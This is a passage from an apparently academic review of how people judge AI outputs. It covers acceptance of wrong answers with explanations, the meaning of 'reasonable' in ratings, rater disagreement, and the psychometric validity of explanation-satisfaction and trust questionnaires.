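| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |
| **Poelitz and colleagues** | | | |
| Original message | 79.0 | 78.3 | 0.7 |
| Message and precise description | 78.6 | 57.1 | 21.5 |
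| Description and hedges on wrong moves | 73.7 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Description and hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1 | 50.2 | 9.9 |
| Original message and view of the board | 64.8 | 30.1 | 34.7 |

The differences can't be compared between studies because the studies used very different questions. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot had answered correctly, which probably explains why participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw only the answer.

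In that study, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, explanations also raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. Sources were more useful because they led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. These results don't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative". The researchers also recommend giving arguments on both sides, because this was the only condition that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, by 7 points. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a difference of less than about 14 points, including this one, could easily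 be due to chance.

People can accept a wrong answer even when its explanation contains evidence against it. One of Kim and colleagues' responses stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations like this, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three responses contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the questions.

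People were worst at judging correctness from the AI's original messages in the puzzle task. The AI had picked the right piece about 36% of the time, but participants put the chance at 77.6% on average. Their AUC was 0.50, so they distinguished right picks from wrong ones no better than chance. The messages often repeated the person's vague description, which sounded cooperative but gave no evidence of which piece the AI had placed.

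When the AI described the piece precisely, people could compare the description with their request, and they accepted far fewer wrong moves. They thought the AI sounded just as confident (85.7 out of 100, compared with 85.5), so the improvement came from the message's content rather than its tone.

Adding expressions of doubt helped even more, but only because Poelitz and colleagues knew which moves were wrong and hedged those. When they used the AI's own measure of uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were right. Acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. Hedges placed almost at random mainly make people more suspicious, rather than better at telling right moves from wrong ones.

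Letting people see the board worked about as well as the well-placed hedges. These participants could tell good moves from bad ones fairly well, but they were still overconfident in the AI, giving an average rating of 53.7 when only 36% of the moves were right.

The format of displayed reasoning may also affect whether people can find an error in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people six formats of GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, factual and logic problems, with an error planted in some of the traces. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound traces. When the reasoning began with a plan, they located only 57.1% and wrongly reported an error in 19.2%.

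Slightly more people still preferred the format with a plan (26%, versus 22% for plain steps). The difference in false alarms is weak evidence because each participant judged only one trace per format in this task, and the percentages probably represent two people and five people. The difference in locating errors is more substantial, although the formats also varied in length and wording. Both results come from people who had been told to look for errors, which assistant users rarely are.

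### When do correctness ratings deserve trust?

Correctness ratings are most trustworthy when raters know the subject, can check the output and have time to do so. The gardener who counted her insect's wings met all three conditions. Many participants in these experiments had none of these advantages, sometimes because the researchers wanted to study people who had to rely on the AI.

Knowing the subject seems to help people judge correctness more than any kind of explanation does. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who saw only the answer, those who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers accurately. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 46.7% accurately, which is close to chance. No kind of explanation raised a group's overall accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. The comparison exaggerates the value of knowledge if people mostly claimed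 to know the solutions to easier problems.

People often don't check an AI's answer even when they can. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click on them. Most of those who clicked still submitted the AI's wrong answer, and they took about twice as long over each question. They may also have been more careful anyway, since people decided for themselves whether to click.

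Extra time helps little when people have no good way to check a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, and the time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.099). People probably spend longest on the hardest claims, which could hide some benefit of extra time. Participants were also poor judges of their own performance. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale even when they were wrong, except in the group that had no supporting material.

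One obvious remedy is to use expert raters, who are more likely to know the subject, recognise a plausible falsehood and know where to look something up. In responses written without special instructions, Hosking and colleagues' experts reported nearly five times as many factual errors as crowdworkers did. But these experts were the researchers themselves, judging texts such as product descriptions and how-to guides, so their advantage may have come from care and motivation rather than specialist knowledge. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained crowdworkers with better incentives might do much of what the experts did.

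Expert ratings also have limits. Experts are expensive, so a study may depend on the habits of two or three people, and a specialist in one subject may know no more than an ordinary reader about another. In some fields, such as psychiatry, qualified people often disagree. An expert's rating also cannot replace a user's when the aim is to learn whether users will be misled. Even if a doctor spots a dangerous error in medical advice, a patient might still believe the advice.

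For that purpose, researchers need both experts to establish which outputs in a sample are right and ordinary users to rate the same outputs. Comparing the two gives the hit rate and the false-acceptance rate. The sample may have to be large. If experts check 100 of System A's answers, only about 20 will be wrong. With one user judging each answer, the estimated false-acceptance rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 21 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 92 wrong answers, or about 460 answers in total. For a system that is wrong only 2% of the time, it takes about 4,600 answers in total.

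Researchers can save work by including more wrong answers, as Palod and colleagues did. But people who see many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use, and the study would then underestimate how many errors they normally accept.

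## What do people mean when they call an output reasonable?

An expert can establish whether an image shows a 6 or a 0, but anyone judging whether a mistake about it was reasonable must first decide what "reasonable" means. The gardener rated her assistant's wrong answer 5 for reasonableness, but someone else could rate it 1 and be using the word just as correctly.

### Five readings of one mistake

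A neural network labelled the handwritten 6 as "0" after training on 0s that looked much like it. Someone rating how reasonable that label is, from 1 to 5, could be answering any of the questions in the table. The third column gives invented ratings for people who see only the label, and the fourth gives invented ratings for people who also see similar images from the training data.

| What "reasonable" means to the rater | Question the rater answers | Label only | Label and examples |
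|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Is this a 0? | 1 | 1 |
| Defensible on the evidence | Did the system have good grounds for answering "0"? | 2 | 4 |
| An error a person might make | Could someone read this as a 0? | 2 | 2 |
| Socially acceptable | Would people put up with this mistake here? | 3 | 3 |
| Follows from the explanation | Do the examples support the label "0"? | No basis for a rating | 5 |

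A rater who asks whether the label was defensible has to decide what counts as the system's evidence. The image gives little reason to answer "0", and although the training data gives a much better reason, the rater learns about that data only from the examples. A rater who imagines other people looking at the digit has no reason to consider the training data, since people learn to read from different material.

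Whether a mistake is socially acceptable depends on what the system is for. A misread digit does little harm in a handwriting exercise, but a rater might give the same mistake a 1 if the digit were part of a drug dose. Raters who judge the label by its explanation could give a wrong label a 5, as in the table. They could also give a correct label a 1, for example if the network correctly labelled a 6 but justified the label with pictures of 8s.

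For a clear 6 that the network labels "6", the first four readings all lead to a high rating. Researchers therefore learn little about which reading people use by studying a system that is nearly always right. In the table, examples raise the rating only for people who are thinking about the system's evidence or its explanation, so the effect of examples on the average rating depends partly on how many such people are in the study.

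### The ordinary concept

Most research on the everyday meaning of "reasonable" comes from law, where jurors may have to decide whether someone took reasonable care. Legal scholars disagree about whether this means the care people usually take or the care they should take. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested a third possibility, that people blend the average with the ideal.

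In the first experiment, 48 people gave what they considered a reasonable number for 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Tobia compared their answers with an earlier study in which other people had estimated the average and the ideal for the same quantities. For 17 of the 20, the mean reasonable number was between the mean estimates of the average and the ideal. When another 59 people answered while imagining that they were jurors, this was true of 18 of the 20.

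A third experiment, with 217 people, used 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes. Participants thought defendants wait an average of 17 weeks for a criminal trial and that the ideal wait would be 7 weeks. Those asked for a legally reasonable wait said 10 weeks on average. Again, the reasonable amount was usually between the average and the ideal, as it was for 11 of the 13 quantities.

The evidence that people blend the average and the ideal was weaker in this experiment when they had no instructions about juries. The ideal alone accounted for 98% of the variation in reasonable amounts across the 13 quantities, and adding the average raised this only to 99%. When people had the legal instructions, both clearly mattered. The context in which people see the word "reasonable" may therefore affect how much weight they give to what is usual.

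Group means alone also don't show that individuals hold a blended concept. If 70% of people had given the ideal wait of 7 weeks and 30% the average of 17, the mean would also be 10 weeks, without anyone blending the two. Tobia considers a different alternative, that people average several competing ideals, and argues that their answers would then fall on both sides of the mean ideal. This doesn't rule out a mixture of people with different concepts. Individual answers could help test for one, because a mixture would produce one cluster near 7 weeks and another near 17. In a later essay, *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (2026), Tobia still favours the blend over the view that ordinary people weigh costs against benefits or apply a demanding moral standard.

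Tobia's participants named amounts, whereas people who evaluate an AI usually rate one output. The finding applies most easily to ratings of a whole system, because an error rate has both an average and an ideal. If people believe that systems that read digits usually get 5 images in 100 wrong, they might call 2 or 3 mistakes reasonable. As AI improves and people expect fewer mistakes, they might call the same error rate unreasonable. Reasonableness ratings could therefore fall from one year to the next because expectations rose, even if the system did not get worse.

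"Reasonable" also differs from "rational", although people often use each word to describe the other. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked 239 people to list three characteristics of people who behave rationally and three of people who behave reasonably. Participants associated both with calm and intelligence, but they more often described rational people as logical or unemotional, and reasonable people as kind, honest or fair. Another 241 people thought a rational person would search all the alternatives for the best one, while a reasonable person would be more willing to accept one that was good enough.

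Published texts showed a similar difference. In over five billion words of online news, 40 of the 100 nouns that most often followed "reasonable" concerned other people or changing circumstances, compared with 4 of the 100 that followed "rational". Writers were also more likely to use "the" with "rational" ("the rational thing to do") and "a" with "reasonable" ("a reasonable decision"), which suggests that several decisions can be reasonable in the same situation.

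The researchers then used economic games to test whether the distinction affects what people expect and do. In one game, a player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger. Participants expected a reasonable person to share more than a rational one. In another experiment, 1,116 people first recalled a time when they had acted either reasonably or rationally, and then played. The recall had a small effect on their behaviour, with those who recalled a reasonable action giving away $4.28 on average and the others $3.96.

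Participants did, however, distinguish being reasonable from being kind. When a player cooperated, was met with selfishness and then stopped cooperating, they considered this reasonable but not kind. The researchers repeated two of the studies in Pakistan with bank employees, street merchants and villagers who relied mostly on barter. Participants there also expected a reasonable person to share more, although the difference was not statistically significant among the bank employees.

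These results matter most for AI systems that give advice or act for someone. Participants in Grossmann and colleagues' experiments generally preferred a rational agent to represent them and a reasonable one for the other side. If an AI assistant concedes a fair price in a negotiation, its user might rate the deal as reasonable but be dissatisfied with it.

The ordinary concept of reasonableness is much less helpful for a digit, which has one right label and no competing interests to balance. *The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, a later preprint, proposes that people associate rational judgement with applying rules to well-defined problems and regard reasonable judgement as a different kind of deliberation. Reading a digit is a very well-defined problem, so people asked to rate how reasonable a label is must stretch the word's meaning, and some may take it to mean "correct".

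### How two readings can hide an effect

When participants disagree about what "reasonable" means, a study is especially likely to miss an effect that occurs under only one reading. In a hypothetical experiment, people rate how reasonable a mistake is on a slider from 0 to 5. Half of them take "reasonable" to mean "correct" and rate the mistake 1 on average. The other half take it to mean "excusable" and rate the mistake 4 on average. Ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.7. Explaining the mistake raises the "excusable" half's ratings by 0.5 and doesn't affect the other half's.

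Among the people it affects, the explanation has a large effect of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Across everyone, it raises the average by only 0.25, from 2.5 to 2.75. The standard deviation across everyone is also much larger, because it includes the gap between the two halves:

√(0.7² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.66

The overall effect is therefore 0.25/1.66, or about 0.15 standard deviations. With 92 people who see the explanation and 92 who don't, the researchers have about a 16% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would need about 790 people per group for an 80% chance. If everyone had read the word as "excusable", about 32 per group would have been enough.

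Finding out what each person takes "reasonable" to mean would help far more than recruiting more people. If the researchers analysed only the 92 people who read it as "excusable", 46 of whom saw the explanation, they would have about a 92% chance of detecting the effect. They should find this out before anyone sees the explanation, because the explanation might change how people read the word. If it led 10 people in every 100 to switch from "correct" to "excusable", the average rating would rise by 0.3 even if nobody's opinion of the mistake had changed, which is more than the 0.25 produced by the real effect.

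The distribution of individual ratings would give some evidence of whether this happened in the digit experiments. If the ratings in each half of the invented experiment follow a bell curve, only about 7% of people would give a rating between 2 and 3, even though the overall average is 2.5. Readers can't see this gap in the middle if a paper reports only the average and standard deviation.

### Do raters really apply different standards?

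Even experts with detailed instructions can apply the same criterion differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with written descriptions of each point. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other responses.

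The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor and values of at least 0.60 are good.

| Criterion | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
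| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Agreement was poor on every criterion for a single psychiatrist's rating, and it stayed below 0.60 even for the average of all three. Agreement on correctness, which the instructions defined as conformity with clinical evidence, was no higher than agreement on empathy. A clear definition therefore does not guarantee agreement, though raters are unlikely to agree more about "reasonable" if it is left undefined.

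In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B looked for empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might drive a person away. Expert C stressed that a response suited to one culture might be wrong for another.

The experts disagreed most clearly about whether a response respected the limits of what an AI should do. Expert C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8. If A gives a response 4 and C gives it 2, the average of 3 reflects neither expert's standard.

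C's scores barely depended on A's. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A had given a 4, but C also gave a 2 to 92% of all responses. The intraclass correlation they used also counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist always scored exactly two points lower than another, the correlation would be low even though both ranked the responses identically. Such a difference would matter little for comparing two chatbots, provided the same people rated both.

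The researchers conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The evidence for this is good on boundaries, where C's scores closely fit C's stated rule, but weaker on the other criteria. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how closely their ratings would have matched if they had repeated them a week later. People can also give a coherent account of their priorities in an interview without having followed them consistently through 360 responses.

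Conversely, raters can use one standard for several criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The first two rounds used five-point scales for many separate criteria, and the last used a simpler yes-or-no check for errors. Two analysts then compared the evaluators' scores and written comments with the criteria they were supposed to apply.

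In the first round, the analysts found that evaluators treated correctness as depth, freedom from bias or consistency, and confused relevance with five other criteria. For the second round, the researchers reworded some questions and removed the names of the criteria from the form, but the confusion continued. The evaluators seemed to rely on a few broad impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer was. They often gave credit for length and the number of references, even when the references were poor.

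Researchers cannot tell from scores alone what a rater had in mind. When three evaluators rated a chatbot's journey plan for relevance, one gave it the lowest score because it had no train schedule. Another made a similar complaint but gave it the middle score, and the third gave it the highest score without comment. In the last round, all three gave one answer about AI in schools the same score, which would count as perfect agreement if a researcher looked only at the scores, but one thought the answer was out of date, another thought it was incomplete and the third thought it was off topic.

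The study was small, and all the evaluators belonged to the research team. The analysts listed which criteria were confused, but not how often each confusion occurred, and some of the overlap may be sensible. For example, an evaluator who marks an answer down on correctness for naming only one of several health problems could be making a fair point about correctness as well as depth.

The two studies suggest different problems with reasonableness ratings. If raters hold different standards, as the psychiatrists did, their ratings will disagree, which may hide real effects. If they rely on a general impression, as Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators often did, their ratings may agree well but add nothing to the correctness ratings.

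### Why keep the rating at all?

Asking only about correctness would avoid these problems but lose a distinction that people care about. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed 33 people sequences of ten images taken near railway tracks. A simulated AI had marked the people it detected in each image. Participants answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

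Participants gave the AI an average rating of 95.0 when it found everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see or identify, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight. They judged the two kinds of miss differently, though a count of errors would treat them alike.

They cared even more about danger. When the AI missed a person who was hard to see, its average rating was 36.3 if the person was on the tracks less than 40 metres from the train, and 81.9 if the person was off the tracks and more than 80 metres away. This gap of 45.6 points is almost four times the gap between hard-to-avoid misses and other misses. An instruction video had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge risk. Two further experiments, each with 33 new participants, produced very similar gaps.

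Danger also complicates the comparison between excusable and inexcusable misses, because people who were hard to see tended to be further from the train. When the missed person was on the tracks close to the train, raters gave hard-to-see misses a lower average rating than obvious ones (36.3, compared with 44.9). At the other positions, they rated obvious misses lower. These comparisons rest on few sequences, but they suggest that raters stop making allowances for a difficult image when someone is about to be hit by a train.

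Müller's experiments show that people can distinguish between errors in at least two ways, by how hard the error was to avoid and by how much harm it could do. These correspond to two different readings of "reasonable", and a rating item that doesn't define the word would mix them. Müller's question did not contain the word "reasonable", so the experiments cannot show that a reasonableness rating would capture these differences.

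People also care about how an AI reached its answer. In a related experiment from *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people evaluated a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. The AI explained each decision with five image snippets that were supposed to represent what it had seen. For a person walking on the tracks, for example, the snippets might show other people walking on tracks. Participants first said whether the decision was correct and then rated how well the AI had done its job, again from 0 to 100.

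The table shows how the average rating depended on the snippets.

| What the snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The same action in the same position relative to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Various actions in the same position | 54.8 |
| One wrong action in the same position | 56.6 |
| The same action in various positions | 39.9 |
| Only an irrelevant similarity, such as clothing | 31.9 |

Participants were fairly forgiving when the snippets showed a person doing the wrong action, such as standing instead of walking, but not when the person was in the wrong position. This makes sense, because position matters much more to whether the scene is dangerous. Participants didn't distinguish between snippets that showed various actions and snippets that all showed the same wrong one. Müller had expected them to prefer the variety, which could be a sign that the AI had learned that the exact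 action doesn't matter. Ratings like these may show which errors people excuse, but they are a poor guide to which errors come from sound reasoning.

The explanation affected ratings even when participants thought the decision was wrong. When the AI called a scene dangerous and participants disagreed, they rated the output 40.7 if the snippets matched closely and 18.3 if the snippets were irrelevant. When they agreed that the scene was dangerous but the snippets were irrelevant, they rated the output 44.3, about the same as when they disagreed but the snippets matched closely. The instructions partly explain this result, since they allowed participants to consider both the decision and the explanation.

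People who take a correctness item literally cannot use it to express these judgements, but others may do so when it is the only item available. This may have happened with the pot pie that a network labelled "lemon". Some participants may have thought the label was partly correct, while others may have wanted to show that the mistake was understandable. A separate item for rating how understandable a mistake is could make the correctness ratings easier to interpret.

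That item would work better without the word "reasonable". To find out whether the system had good grounds for its answer, researchers can ask how well the image supports the label. They can also ask how likely a careful person would be to make the same mistake, how acceptable the mistake would be in a stated use, or how well the examples support the label. They can interview a few participants beforehand to check whether people understand the chosen question as intended.

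Clearer wording may not be enough when errors have serious consequences, since participants in the railway experiments considered danger even though they knew the AI could not. Researchers could ask separately how dangerous a miss is and how hard it was to avoid, so that people can express both judgements. One answer could still influence the other through a halo effect, so it would be wise to include some misses that are dangerous but hard to avoid and others that are harmless but easy to avoid.

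## What does a satisfaction questionnaire add up?

A reasonableness item can mix several judgements because raters interpret the word "reasonable" differently. A satisfaction questionnaire mixes judgements explicitly, since people answer questions about several matters and the researcher averages their answers into one score. That average describes a person's satisfaction only if the items are related closely enough to be combined.

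Many studies of explainable AI use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, including the digit experiments in which satisfaction hardly changed with the error rate. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced the scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), and *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) presented a shorter version.

### Eight items and one definition

Hoffman and colleagues defined explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system. This definition is narrower than both the everyday meaning of satisfaction and what the scale covers.

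Suppose the gardener who photographed an insect reads two explanations of her AI assistant. One describes in detail how the assistant compares photographs. The other covers how often the assistant is right, which insects it confuses and when to count the wings. The table lists the subjects of the eight items, with invented ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Subject of the item | How it works | Track record |
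|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the tool works | 5 | 1 |
| Finding the explanation satisfying | 4 | 2 |
| Sufficient detail | 4 | 1 |
| Completeness | 4 | 1 |
| How to use the tool | 1 | 4 |
| Usefulness to the person's goals | 2 | 4 |
| How accurate the tool is | 1 | 5 |
| When to trust the tool and when not to | 1 | 4 |
| **Average of all eight** | **2.75** | **2.75** |
| **Average without the trust item** | **3.00** | **2.57** |

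The explanation of how the assistant works should be much more satisfying by the definition, because the gardener feels that she understands the assistant after reading it, but the scale gives a tie. Only the item about understanding closely matches the definition. Detail and completeness may contribute to a feeling of understanding. The item about finding the explanation satisfying leaves the rater to decide what satisfaction is. The other four items are about what a person can do with the explanation.

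The 2023 version has no trust item. Leaving it out breaks the tie in the invented example, although the gardener's opinions are the same, so averages from the two versions can't be used interchangeably. The new version also replaces "I understand" with "I know" in the item about how the tool works, and the definition now requires users to feel they "sufficiently" understand. *Measures for explainable AI* adds a warning that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is fragmentary or wrong. But the items about accuracy, goals and using the tool remain, so the scale still covers more than the definition does.

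The origin of the items helps explain this mixture. Hoffman and colleagues searched the psychological literature for attributes of explanations, such as completeness and usefulness, and wrote items about them. They used nearly the same wording for a separate Goodness Checklist, in which researchers judge an explanation by answering yes or no to seven statements. The two instruments differ mainly in who answers and when. A user who completes the satisfaction scale is therefore partly evaluating the explanation as well as reporting a feeling.

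Later studies have used the items in different forms and under different names. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used all eight items, including the one about trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used a similar list that focused more narrowly on the feeling of satisfaction. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used the seven items from the 2023 version on a seven-point scale, but called them an "Explainability Scale" and credited them to a different framework. Scores for "satisfaction" in one study and "explainability" in another could therefore come from the same items.

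### What did the validation establish?

Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting sponsored by DARPA, a US defence research agency, to judge whether each of nine draft items was essential for measuring explanation satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. Most were computer scientists, engineers or other researchers, and three were psychologists. Many were confused by an item about whether the explanation contained irrelevant details, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was the only item where agreeing with the statement counted against the explanation.

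Hoffman and colleagues scored the judges' support for each item on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that half of the judges supported it. Average support was 0.43 among people with PhDs and 0.60 among computer scientists. The researchers cited 0.50 as the minimum, but still described the results as reasonably high agreement. They also counted "useful but not essential" as support, which is lenient because a question about accuracy can be useful in a study of explanations without measuring satisfaction.

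The researchers then tested whether good explanations scored higher than bad ones on the scale. Experts wrote good explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control and directions on a phone. The researchers wrote bad ones, with irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight students and junior researchers at the researchers' institute rated both sets. The good explanations received an average total of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00.

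The paper reports this difference as F = .455 with p < .08, but these figures are inconsistent. F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and an F of .455 with eight people would give a p-value of about .53. If four people rated each kind of explanation, the reported averages and standard deviations (3.40 and 11.46) give an F of 4.55 and a p-value of .077, so the decimal point in .455 is probably in the wrong place.

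Eight items rated from 1 to 5 have a maximum total of 40, so the reported average of 42.75 is impossible. If the volunteers had also answered the discarded ninth item, the maximum would have been 45, but then the average would not be for the scale that Hoffman and colleagues published.

Even with the corrected F, the result is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 27 points, so with only eight volunteers, it remains possible that the scale does not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. A larger study would probably show a difference, since the bad explanations contained errors. But the single question "Is this a good explanation?" would probably pass the same test. Hoffman and colleagues called this a test of discriminant validity, which usually means showing that a measure does not correlate too strongly with measures of other attributes. They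 did not test whether satisfaction scores differ from, say, ratings of trust or general liking.

### What does Cronbach's alpha measure?

The remaining evidence for the scale is its internal consistency, which researchers usually measure with Cronbach's alpha. If the items have equal variances, alpha depends only on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation with one another, *r*:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

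The formula follows from the variance of the total score. If every item has a variance of 1, the items' variances add *k* to the variance of the total, and their correlations add *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. Alpha is the share of the total's variance that comes from the correlations, multiplied by *k*/(*k* − 1) so that alpha is 1 when the items are perfectly correlated.

Hoffman and colleagues reported an alpha of .86 and an average correlation between items of .71. With eight items of equal variance, that correlation gives an alpha of .95 (5.68/5.97). Unequal variances could lower alpha, but one item would need a standard deviation about four times that of the others to bring it down to .86.

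The mistake is more likely to be in the correlation than in alpha. An alpha of .86 requires an average correlation between items of about .43, and each item would then correlate with the total at about .71 on average. The reported .71 may therefore be this item-total correlation, mislabelled. The paper's range of .41 to .76 for the item-total correlations is consistent with this. If the items had correlated with one another at .71, their correlations with the total would have averaged more than .80.

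The section of *Measures for explainable AI* that presents the revised scale gives no alpha, correlation or F, so it does not correct these figures. The 2018 paper also does not say whose answers produced the alpha. If they came from the 35 specialists, an alpha of .86 means that those who considered one item essential tended to consider the others essential too. It would not measure how consistently users answer.

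Suppose that the .86 is right and came from users. It would still not show that the scale measures one thing. In an invented example, eight items form two clusters of four, like the top and bottom halves of the gardener's table. Items in the same cluster correlate at .7 and items in different clusters at .2. There are 12 pairs within clusters and 16 between them, so the average correlation is

(12 × .7 + 16 × .2) / 28 ≈ .41

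and alpha is .85. Yet the two cluster totals correlate at only .26, so knowing how well someone thinks they understand the tool says little about whether they think they can use it. Each cluster alone has an alpha of .90.

Alpha also rises as a scale gets longer. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical questionnaires, repeats the psychologist Cortina's example of a scale with three unrelated dimensions, where items on the same dimension correlate at .30. Alpha is .28 with six items and .64 with 18, although the longer scale still has three unrelated dimensions. In simulations reported in *Development of a Microsoft Excel tool for applying a factor retention criterion*, most alphas were above .80 however weakly the dimensions were related.

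Researchers nevertheless often treat a high alpha as proof that a scale measures one thing. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* describes a study in which researchers drew this conclusion from alphas of .90 to .92. The habit matters because, as *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* notes, alpha is often the only evidence researchers report for a questionnaire.

A very high alpha can even be a warning that some items repeat each other. A researcher could raise alpha by adding "I am satisfied with this explanation" to a scale that already has "This explanation is satisfying". The new item would correlate strongly with the old one but add almost no information about the person.

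### When is it reasonable to add up the answers?

Whether items should correlate depends on how they relate to the attribute. In a reflective scale, one attitude produces all the answers, as the temperature of a room affects every thermometer in it. The answers should therefore agree closely, apart from random errors, and removing one item does not change what the others measure.

In a formative scale, or index, the items together make up the quantity being measured. A vehicle inspection, for example, might award points for the brakes, lights and tyres. Good brakes do not cause good lights, so the points need not correlate, and a low alpha would not be a fault. But leaving out the brakes would change what the inspection measures.

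A total score on a reflective scale is defensible if a single attitude can explain the correlations between the items. Averaging the answers then cancels out some of their random error. For an index, the researcher instead has to defend the choice of components, their weights and the assumption that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That assumption fails when a component is essential, as brakes are to a car.

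The definition of explanation satisfaction implies a reflective scale, because it names one feeling that should influence every answer. That feeling plausibly influences answers to the item about sufficient detail, but it is less likely to influence answers to the item about accuracy. An explanation that states a tool's error rate gives people a reason to agree with the accuracy item whether or not they feel that they understand the tool. If they agree for that reason, the scale would fail the causal test of validity proposed by Borsboom and colleagues.

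A developer could instead treat the eight items as an index. An explanation that is clear, complete and usable and that discloses errors is a sensible goal, and the total could summarise how close users think it comes. The total would then measure perceived quality rather than a feeling of understanding, and the developer would need a reason for weighting the items equally. In a medical tool, knowing when not to trust the output might matter far more than whether the explanation seems complete.

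The satisfaction items in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* correlated strongly. This could be because they reflect one attitude or because of a halo effect, and the strength of the correlations cannot show which interpretation is right.

The correlations also depend on what a study varies. If half the participants read an explanation that states the error rate and half read one that doesn't, answers about accuracy may correlate less with the other answers. This difference may never appear if everyone reads the same explanation.

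### How factor analysis tests a total

Factor analysis tests whether a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors, can account for the correlations between items. An item's loading is the strength of its relation to a factor. If there is only one factor, two items should correlate at the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of .8 and .7 should correlate at .56.

A single factor fits the example with two clusters poorly. If it relates equally to all eight items, the model predicts a correlation of about .41 for every pair, but the actual correlations are .7 within a cluster and .2 between clusters. A model with two factors, one for each cluster, fits much better. With loadings of .84 and a correlation of .29 between the factors, it predicts .84 × .84 ≈ .7 within a cluster and .84 × .84 × .29 ≈ .2 between clusters.

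Exploratory factor analysis estimates how many factors best describe the data. Confirmatory factor analysis tests a structure the researcher specifies in advance and can compare rival structures. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) used confirmatory analysis to test a popular trust questionnaire published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000. The questionnaire has five items about distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven about trust. Its developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so researchers often reverse-score the distrust items and average all 12.

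Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. In each pair, one system behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad vehicle did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. The table compares how well one-factor and two-factor models fitted the ratings.

| Measure of fit | Usual threshold | One factor | Two factors |
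|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (misfit, allowing for the model's complexity) | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR (typical error in the predicted correlations) | at most .08 | .085 | .051 |
| CFI (improvement over assuming unrelated items) | at least .95 | .887 | .952 |

A one-factor model missed all three fit thresholds. A two-factor model fitted considerably better but still missed the threshold for RMSEA. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately rather than calculate a single total.

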